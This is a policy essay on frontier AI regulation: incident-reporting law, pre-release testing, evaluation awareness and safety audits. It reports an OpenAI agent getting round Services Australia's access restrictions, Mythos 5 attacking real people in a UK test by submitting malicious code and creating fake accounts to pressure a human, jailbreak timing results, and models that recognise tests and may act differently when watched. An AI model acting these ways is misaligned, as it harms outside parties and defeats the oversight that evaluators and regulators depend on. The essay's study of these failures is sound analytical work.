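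OpenAI probably had no duty under American law to report any of this. SB 53 was in force, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for catastrophe. The remaining possibility is the clause on deception, which applies when a model deceives its own developer to defeat controls. The published accounts instead describe an agent that got around Services Australia's restrictions. If evidence emerged that the agent had also hidden its actions from OpenAI, the exception for deception tests would not easily apply, because the evaluation was about medical spending. Prosecutors would still have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

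California had already said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported. The RAISE Act uses the same definition, so it would not have required a report even if it had been in force. Illinois's law was not in force either.

The EU Code is a better candidate. OpenAI signed it, and the Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. If this breach was serious enough to count, OpenAI would have had to report it to the AI Office within five days of becoming aware of it, or by about 17 August. OpenAI could argue that the breach happened outside Europe, and that the AI Act's exemption for research and testing covered an internal evaluation. I find the second argument stronger, though neither is certain to succeed.

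If the FRONTIER Act had been law, it would probably have applied, because this break-in looks like a loss of control for the same reason as the one at Hugging Face. The report would have been due by about 15 August if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

But that report would have gone to the US federal government. None of the American texts requires a developer to tell the victim of an incident. SB 53 allows California to forward an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. New York's wording is looser, allowing its office to send reports to "other governmental entities". A company could therefore comply fully with any of these laws without telling the Australian government, which would have to rely on someone else to pass on the news.

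The deadlines would also have left most of the delay in place. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell his government, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* put the gap at 84 days from the breach. About 54 of those passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. Every deadline in the table starts when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, except the Code's, which starts when the company becomes aware of it. A 72-hour rule would have cut the wait to about 57 days. A developer that never reviewed its old logs would never have triggered a deadline, so a duty to look for incidents may be worth more than a shorter reporting deadline.

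OpenAI attributed the month between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its policy for publishing cases of misaligned behaviour, as described by Tom's Hardware, puts those that affect a third party on a "Slow Track". An early announcement could lead other attackers to a hole that the victim has not yet closed, which is a good reason to delay telling the public but hardly justifies a delay in telling the victim.

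The Australian side also lost time, because the inbox received hoaxes and staff checked it once a day. A law that names a recipient, with staff on duty to read what arrives, would fix that part of the problem fairly cheaply. Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

The public accounts lack several facts that would settle the legal questions. OpenAI has not said which model the agent used or how much computation went into training it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a frontier model under American law. It is also unclear whether the agent evaded any of OpenAI's own monitoring. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* reported that the agent may have affected three other Australian bodies, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, but the government had not confirmed this. OpenAI's emails do not show when its staff first had reason to suspect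 a breach, which may have been before 12 August.

### The argument for disclosure first

California chose these duties as a first step. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened a group of experts to propose a different approach, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

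The report responds to the evidence dilemma behind SB 53, which is that companies hold most of the evidence needed to write a good rule. It argues that requiring disclosure is a fairly easy way to get that evidence. As a warning, it cites the tobacco industry, where cigarette companies delayed regulation for decades by keeping their own research on the harm of smoking from the public. It also recommends outside evaluation, so that the public does not have to take the companies' word.

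The report said that inaction would be very harmful if those who fear the most extreme risks are right. SB 53's preamble also says that more legislation "may be needed" for smaller developers and models behind the frontier.

I find the argument persuasive as a reason to begin with disclosure, but it works only if the disclosures contain something new and reach someone who can change the rules. According to the preamble, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The new information would therefore have to come largely from incident reports and internal-risk summaries, which the public cannot read.

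### What SB 53's first year has produced

There is no public count of incident reports under SB 53. State law exempts these reports, and the internal-risk summaries, from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing yearly reports on incidents in 2027, but it will combine and anonymise the information, so readers will not learn which company's models were involved (Johnson 2025, CalMatters). A large developer on the default schedule would have owed about three internal-risk summaries by the end of September. There is no public record of whether each company sent them or what officials did with them.

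The first incident report could well be almost empty, although there were many incidents in 2026. Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, listed cases in which systems from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and a hijacking of a German website in May that Reuters linked to OpenAI. SB 53 did not cover those either. An official who relied on the mandatory reports might therefore think that few incidents had occurred that year.

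No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, and enforcement has so far relied on other laws. In September, the California Department of Justice announced a subpoena as part of an investigation that began with the Hugging Face breach (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta sued in November, alleging public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), which does not mention SB 53. Bonta's office said it did not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

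A defender of disclosure could fairly reply that this is evidence of a badly drawn definition, and only weak evidence against disclosure itself. If SB 53 had covered every loss of control, as the FRONTIER Act would, California would have received reports on at least some of these events within 15 days of their discovery. The state could easily make that change. In August, OpenAI itself called for legislators to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

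In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described transparency laws as the right place to start, with narrower rules to follow as evidence of particular dangers emerged. In June he argued that disclosure no longer suffices. By then Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model because of what it could do to other people's software, the kind of evidence the January essay had said should lead to further rules.

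The Medicare breach supports Amodei on one point that a better definition cannot fix. The agent had finished its work in the portal almost eight weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed, so even a perfect report would have come after the breach. Preventing the next one depends on what the company does before it runs the agent, and a published framework lets outsiders read about those precautions but not check them. Outside researchers have examined some of the recent hacks in detail, but only because OpenAI chose to give them access, as Mission Local pointed out.

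## Testing models before release

A published framework lists the tests a developer intends to run, but finding out how a model performs on them requires hands-on testing, preferably while the developer can still change the model.

### From request to report

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next month and asks an outside group to test whether the model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The group needs time and access to the model, and the developer decides how much of each it gets.

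Outside evaluators usually have little time to test a model before release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that they often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model, but it received four and narrowed the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

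Evaluators also need a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so a group that tests only that version learns how well the refusals work but much less about what a thief could do with the weights. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The EU's Code of Practice has a longer list of what adequate access can include. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering.

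To test for dangerous capabilities, testers give the model questions and tasks in a field such as hacking or biology and score the results. A high score is easy to interpret because the model has done the tasks. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. The second explanation is harder to rule out after four days of testing than after twenty.

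The testers then try to get past the safeguards on the version that the public will get. The UK AI Security Institute times how long its staff need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. That time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Needing several hours would stop a casual user but probably not a determined group. The institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

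**Behaviour.** These tests look for harmful actions that nobody requested. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by submitting malicious code to a software project. It also created fake accounts to press a human into approving the code, as The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reported. No harm resulted.

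The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its actions so far and either let it carry on or asked whether carrying on would be harmful. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people, so asking the question alone would not have revealed this behaviour.

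There are no common rules for what an evaluation report must include. Some evaluators publish their reports in full, and those that follow AEF-1 disclose the conditions they worked under. Readers need to know those conditions to interpret the result, because a finding of no dangerous ability is much weaker after four days of testing a model with safeguards than after twenty days of testing one without them. There is a separate dispute over whether a bad finding should be able to stop a release.

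### The governments' testers

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. On that day it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with it since 2024, renegotiated theirs. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and after release, and staff from other agencies can take part.

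Despite these partnerships, CAISI's position is not fully secure. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Congress has never given it permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The White House pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up Anthropic equity to take the post. Experts who understand frontier models have often worked at the companies that build them, so a ban on such ties would leave few candidates.

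According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the British institute had been testing models for two years by December 2025, covering cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

Private groups such as METR and SecureBio test what developers let them test. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that groups without a relationship with a lab often cannot get full access. Hatheway would like a network of independent institutes, at universities or nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding.

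### The executive order's 30 days

Section 3 of the June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to "covered" models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". These are selected organisations that get early use of a model, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Public release may come later still, and the order sets no interval for it. News coverage often described the order more broadly, as giving the government a look at new models before the public gets them.

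Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still comply with the wording. Section 3 does not require anyone to test the model in that time or to publish a result, and it expressly bars its use to create a mandatory licence.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The benchmark is classified. Keeping it secret makes some sense, since a public hacking test could help attackers and would let developers train their models to do well on it, but outsiders cannot judge whether the test is any good.

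The order covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". However long the window, it would not apply to a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens. The government would see such a model early only through CAISI's separate agreements.

### CAISI or the National Security Agency

OpenAI published its own proposal on the day Trump signed the order. It wants CAISI, a civilian body, to lead. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, told Politico that CAISI has the "sophisticated testing" the job needs and already has a close relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic. Lehane also wanted clear criteria for when a model crosses the threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless praised the order.

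The order gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the decisive role. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) build the benchmark and the framework together. The NSA's director then decides which models count as covered, after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the head of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The order does not mention CAISI and does not cancel its agreements, so a developer could be dealing with both CAISI and the NSA.

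There is a reasonable case for choosing the NSA, because it has deep expertise in breaking into computers, which is the order's main concern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. The federation proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work and do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants published criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

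Hatheway doubts that either agency is the right answer. CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, an odd role for an independent examiner. Both agencies also concentrate on national security, so neither would check, for example, whether a model leaks personal data. CAISI seems the better choice for the dangers that most frontier laws target, since it already tests for biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. But it would need the NSA's help with classified methods and a more secure legal footing.

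### The European rule

The EU comes closest to requiring outside tests. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice promise to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The AI Act itself only recommends outside evaluators, NPR reported. But a signatory that skipped them would depart from its chosen method of showing compliance with the Act.

A signatory can go without the promised outside evaluators only if the model is already proven comparably safe or the signatory cannot secure any evaluators after reasonable efforts.

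If outsiders test a developer's model in September and the developer releases a modest update in October, the comparably-safe exception makes sense, because a second full review would occupy scarce evaluators and reveal very little. But someone has to show that the update is comparably safe, and that will probably be the developer, using its own tests. Those tests are a weaker substitute for an outside check when the change is larger.

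The other exception depends on how hard a developer looks for outside evaluators. A developer that starts calling them ten days before launch may find them all busy. That hardly seems a reasonable effort, though the AI Office might have to decide. The exception will also apply more often as more developers compete for the same few evaluators, which is when outside testing would be most useful.

### Four models in seven weeks

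Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Full 30-day government reviews of all four would have totaled 120 days of review.

One team reviewing the four models in turn, at 30 days each, would need 120 days, but Google released them in 49. To keep up, the government would have to review an average of about 2.4 models at once, which is the rate of release multiplied by the length of a review (4 ÷ 49 × 30). The table gives this average for other review lengths, and for the case in which all five developers with CAISI agreements released models at Google's pace.

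| Length of each review | Models under review at once, one developer | Models under review at once, five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 calendar days (what SecureBio had for Astra) | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 14 days (the upper end of usual notice) | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 28 days (20 business days, as in AEF-1) | 2.3 | 11.4 |
| 30 days (the maximum in the executive order) | 2.4 | 12.2 |

The right-hand column is a stress test. Nobody has shown that all five developers release this fast, and the order covers only models with strong hacking skills, which may exclude some of Google's four. Still, CAISI's record suggests that testing capacity would be tight. It did forty-odd evaluations between 2024 and May 2026, or around two a month, while Google alone released about two and a half models a month that autumn.

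If the government had enough testers, reviews would delay each model by 30 days, but the number of releases in a year would stay about the same because a company could submit its next model while the last was under review. However, at one model every 12 days, Google would submit its second and third models before it received the report on the first. A fault in the first might well be in the other two.

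OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a law that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), once it has enough expertise and staff, to evaluate the most capable models within a fixed period before public release. Further rules would settle when a modified model needs a new evaluation. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI ran late, the developer could release the model without penalty.

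That last rule protects companies from waiting indefinitely, but it makes the testing duty depend on CAISI's budget. Congress could weaken testing by underfunding the agency, without changing the law. OpenAI asks for measures to prevent this, including permanent legal authority, faster hiring, classified computing facilities and staff from the security agencies. Without them, the number of models released untested would be highest in the busiest months for releases.

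### What a pass proves

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Adding more testers cannot fix this problem. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a British government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of its behaviour.

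The model raised the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of runs, but this figure does not show whether it then acted differently. Testers could check by comparing runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it does not, but only about four in every hundred runs would fall in the second group.

Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal signals to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, this happened in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, which readers need to know to decide how far to discount the results.

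It could go either way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), whose authors include British government researchers, describes both possibilities. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no consequences. The evidence so far is mixed:

- In *SayDo* (2026), researchers tested models that control robots. One open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it did not. Yet in one episode a model guessed that the right answer in a test might be to refuse a dangerous pour, decided that the testers probably wanted it done, and poured.
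- OpenAI found the opposite pattern with warnings. Models that often reason about how a test works respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. OpenAI calls this "somewhat surprising".
- Some experiments add or remove a model's written remarks about being tested. In open-weight reasoning models this has changed the answers slightly at most, according to the review of earlier work in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The same review cites an experiment in which changing a model's awareness from the inside did shift its behaviour, in directions that differed between models.

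Evaluators cannot apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness, such as adding ten points to the misbehaviour rate. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

Models show fewer signs of recognizing a test when the test is more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared ordinary alignment tests with simulations of real use. These signs were 100 to 1,000 times more common in the ordinary tests than in real traffic, while the simulations stayed within 2.6 times the real rate. OpenAI builds such simulations from past conversations with users. Outside evaluators don't have those conversations unless the developer supplies them, and past conversations will contain few examples of uses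 that only a new model makes possible. OpenAI also warns that a mistake in a simulated tool's response can reveal that the model is being tested.

A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some results much more than others. The same researchers found no written signs of alignment-test awareness in their capability tests, so a finding that a model can write working attack code is more reliable than a finding that it never misuses such code. Bad behaviour in a test is also stronger evidence than good behaviour. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it attacked in the British test were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault anyway. A model that wrongly concludes its victims are simulated could presumably do the same after release.

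### The sceptics

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until May 2026 and still an adviser to the president, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Many researchers share part of that doubt. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies evaluation, told NPR that nobody knows how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to test models that think nobody is watching.

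But Mallen also thinks the tests provide fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. OpenAI found that models that scored better on its test of respect for warnings also tended to do better in real use, even though the test got the absolute rates wrong. A developer can use such a test to check whether a new model is worse than the last one. The test is less useful for deciding whether a model is safe enough when the last one offers no guide, for instance because the new model has a dangerous skill the last one lacked.

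"Pseudoscience" therefore seems too strong. The word would also apply to the developers' own testing, which relies on many of the same methods. That is awkward for Sacks, who told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that making the products safe is the companies' job. A company cannot do that job without tests, and its staff have more reason than an outsider to accept a favorable result.

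Sacks also objects that a proposed federal testing body would cause delays. In August he called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China pulled ahead. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a blog post sympathetic to Sacks, reproduces the remarks. Sacks compared the proposed body to aviation and drug regulators, which he said take years to approve a product.

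The capacity figures lend this objection some support, since an understaffed CAISI would build up a queue if testing were compulsory. Hiring enough testers and setting a deadline could prevent that. A thirty-day delay would hurt a company in a close race, but it is much shorter than a delay of years. Trump has moved somewhat away from Sacks's view, as the September accord recommends outside evaluators.

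A more constructive criticism is that governments rely too heavily on testing before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts that this testing is necessary but would rely mainly on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and repeatedly renewing their authorisation. This would catch some of the problems that tests miss because the model recognises it is being tested. But it depends on monitors being able to see what a model is doing, often by reading its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make this possible across the British institute's pre-release tests and found that many are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

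## Auditing a company's safety practices

An auditor examines the company, while tests examine a model that the company may replace within weeks. A compliance audit checks whether the company follows its own safety plan, and an adequacy assessment checks whether its safety practices are sufficient. The two can reach opposite verdicts on the same company, depending on how much its plan demands.

### A weak plan, followed perfectly

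Suppose a developer's framework contains two promises. The first is to give each new model fifty multiple-choice questions about biological weapons and hold back any model that answers more than 45 correctly. The second is that a manager will "consider" the risks before the developer's own staff use a model. The developer keeps both promises for a year. It tests every model, none gets more than 45 right, and the manager files a signed note each time.

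A compliance auditor would find complete records and no deviations. An auditor assessing adequacy would ask whether a multiple-choice test can measure a model's ability to coach a beginner through laboratory work, why the developer chose the figure of 45, and what the manager would do on finding a serious risk. The developer may have no good answer to these questions even though it has kept all its promises.

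A company with stricter safety commitments can get a worse audit than one with weaker commitments. Suppose a company promises outside evaluators 20 working days with each model and on one occasion gives them 15. Its auditor has to report a deviation, but the auditor of a company that never promised or gave outsiders any access does not. If customers and officials look only at compliance, the easiest way to get a clean audit is to promise less.

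Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has similarly complained that Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its best-known plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the exchange, in which Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

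If Calvin's description is right and the compliance framework is the plan Anthropic publishes to satisfy the law, an auditor would measure the company against that framework and could ignore the stricter policy. Amodei has a point about flexibility, since a company writing rules for models that do not exist yet will get some of them wrong. But the more discretion a company keeps, the more it matters that an outsider judges how the company uses it.

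### The yearly audit

Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act, in the bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, provides for a compliance audit by an independent third party. The auditor can see unredacted documents and talk to staff, although the company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises without taking notes.

The auditor must then report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework, describe any material deviations and give the reasons for them. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. This assessment could reveal that a safety chief is being ignored. The auditor's recommendations, however, are about improving compliance, and section 4(c) does not require advice on strengthening the framework itself.

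If an audit found that a developer had broken its own framework, the developer would probably also have broken the law, as under SB 53, and the civil penalty would be up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. The developer with the fifty questions would pay nothing unless its plan fell short of the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks.

Law firms differ on the scope of the yearly audit in Illinois's SB 315. DLA Piper (2026) quotes a duty to audit compliance with the law's section on frameworks, which would probably limit the audit to the framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a broader audit that assesses the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act's obligations. On that reading, an auditor would also check duties such as incident reporting.

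Even on the narrower reading, the Illinois law goes a little further than the federal bill. The auditor checks the company against the law's requirements for a framework, so could object if the framework omitted a required topic. Weak coverage of a topic would be harder to fault because, as Wilson Sonsini notes, the test is again whether the developer "substantially complied".

Neither California nor New York required independent audits when Illinois acted, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. California has since adopted its own audit standards.

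| | FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have it | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Question | Did the company follow its framework? | Do its framework and practices reduce catastrophic risk enough? | Did the company meet the law's framework requirements? |
| Examiner | Independent third party | Licensed verification organisation | Independent third party |
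| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months | Yearly |
| Start | One year after enactment, or 90 days after the company qualifies, if later | One year after the government licenses an organisation with spare capacity, or 90 days after the company qualifies, if later | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company qualifies, if later |

### The continuing assessment

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, on adequacy assessment, requires a very large developer to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO). The government licenses IVOs after checking their methods and their independence from the industry. The IVO assesses the developer's framework, its governance, how it monitors risks and what it does about the risks it finds.

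The IVO decides how often to report, but it cannot leave more than six months between reports. Suppose the bill has become law and an IVO delivers a report on 1 March 2029. The rest of the cycle would run like this:

- 1 March: The IVO sends the report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot hold it back or negotiate over it first.
- By 15 March: The company tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or means to do, about each recommendation.
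- By 22 March: The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- By 31 March: The company sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the IVO's main concerns and its opinion. By the same day the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.
- By 1 September: The IVO delivers its next report.

If Google kept releasing models as quickly as it did in autumn 2026, it would release about fifteen in the six months between reports. The bill deals with this through out-of-cycle reports. If the IVO concludes on 10 May that a new model's abilities have invalidated its March finding, it must report this by 17 May. The company must answer by 24 May, and the IVO must give an opinion on the answer by 31 May. The company's response reaches the Under Secretary by 7 June.

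If the IVO thinks the danger is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can issue an emergency order. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

When an assessment finds a company's practices inadequate but there is no emergency, the bill does not expressly require the company to make the recommended corrections. Section 5 requires the company to describe how it will carry them out, and penalises it for failing to respond or for misrepresenting what it has done. The Under Secretary's regulations must set out when corrective action is mandatory, so the force of the assessment would depend heavily on rules that have not yet been written. Until they are, a company with an unfavourable opinion would face publicity and the attention of officials, which may be enough to prompt corrections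 from a company that sells to governments and large businesses.

The first assessment report could also take about two years from enactment to appear. That assumes officials take the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and license an IVO the day they finish, and that the company and the IVO then use all the time allowed them.

### Benefits that outweigh the risk

An IVO judges whether a company's practices are adequate by the bill's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO has to consider how likely and how large the benefits and harms are.

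Take a model with a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion loss. These figures are invented, as are all the others in this part. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss:

0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion loss, so the expected loss is $50 billion. If the developer estimates the model's benefits at $100 billion, the model passes a test that compares benefits with expected losses, and it would keep passing until the chance of disaster reached 2%. But $5 trillion is roughly a sixth of what the American economy produces in a year, and most people would probably not want a company to take a 1% chance of causing that loss for the sake of a successful product.

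Regulators commonly weigh benefits against risks. Drug regulators, for example, approve cancer medicines with severe side effects because the disease is worse. The patient who takes the medicine bears most of the risk and receives most of the benefit. With an AI model, by contrast, the benefits go largely to the developer and its customers, while a catastrophe could harm people who never used it.

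The comparison also treats each model separately. If a developer released ten models like this one, each would pass, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10% if their risks were independent. If two models were equally dangerous, the one with the larger market would need fewer safeguards because its benefits would be greater.

The result would depend heavily on how an assessor counted the benefits. Suppose a rival already sells a model that is almost as good, so the new one adds only $5 billion in value. If the assessor counted only that added value, the benefits would fall far short of the $50 billion expected loss and the model would fail. The bill refers to the model's "anticipated benefits", which could mean either its total benefits or only the value it adds. The developer will also usually know more than the assessor about likely sales and uses.

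A fixed risk limit would set a maximum probability of catastrophe in law. A developer whose model exceeded it would have to add safeguards or hold the model back, however useful it was. American nuclear regulators use a similar target, that an accident damaging a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The table compares a limit of 0.01% per model with the bill's standard.

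| Chance of a $5 trillion loss | Expected loss | Anticipated benefits | Benefits outweigh risk? | Within a 0.01% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $150 billion | $100 billion | No | No |
| 1% | $50 billion | $100 billion | Yes | No |
| 0.005% | $250 million | $100 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 0.005% | $250 million | $100 million | No | Yes |

In the second row, the limit stops a valuable model that the bill would allow. The last row shows the opposite case, a fairly safe model with so little value that even a small risk is not worth taking. A law could use both tests and apply the limit first.

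The strongest argument against a fixed limit on risk is that it could block a model that reduces other dangers, such as one that finds and repairs software flaws before criminals find them. A lawmaker could allow an exception for such models, but every developer would then claim it. The hardest part of the job would also remain, because someone still has to decide whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 0.01%, and nobody can measure that well for today's models. A limit does remove the argument over benefits, where a developer could most easily bias the answer.

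### How sure an auditor can be

Two auditors may reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can assess mainly the properties of a particular system. AAL-1 matched the industry's best practice in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at that level see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risk across the whole organisation.

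AAL-3 and AAL-4 do not exist in practice because the techniques and organisations they would need are not ready. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. Companies have deceived financial auditors often enough to suggest how hard this would be. An AI auditor might have to confirm, for instance, that the model being audited is the one the company uses and that the company has disclosed every training run.

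The levels measure confidence in the auditor's findings and apply to either kind of audit. An AAL-4 compliance audit of the developer with the fifty questions would establish beyond reasonable doubt that it had followed its plan, even though the plan was poor.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when one of those assumptions stops being true. The FRONTIER Act's out-of-cycle reports are similar, except that the IVO has to notice the change and act on it.

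### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The closest thing to a public adequacy assessment is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's own reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system, "Model 2", that the company used internally. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, as "low". The rating was "very low" in February, according to the Japanese news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (ITmedia).

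Anthropic built its case from eight claims. It argued that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of any remaining harm. It also listed weaknesses in this argument, including that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic included Claude's review of the assessment.

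Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight", and it ranks near the bottom of the assurance scale because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions.

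The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would have prevented it. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

They agreed that the risk is low mainly because the model's capabilities are limited, which the word "low" alone does not convey. That reason will not hold for a more capable model, and the case for low risk would then rest only on the safeguards and tests that METR found unconvincing.

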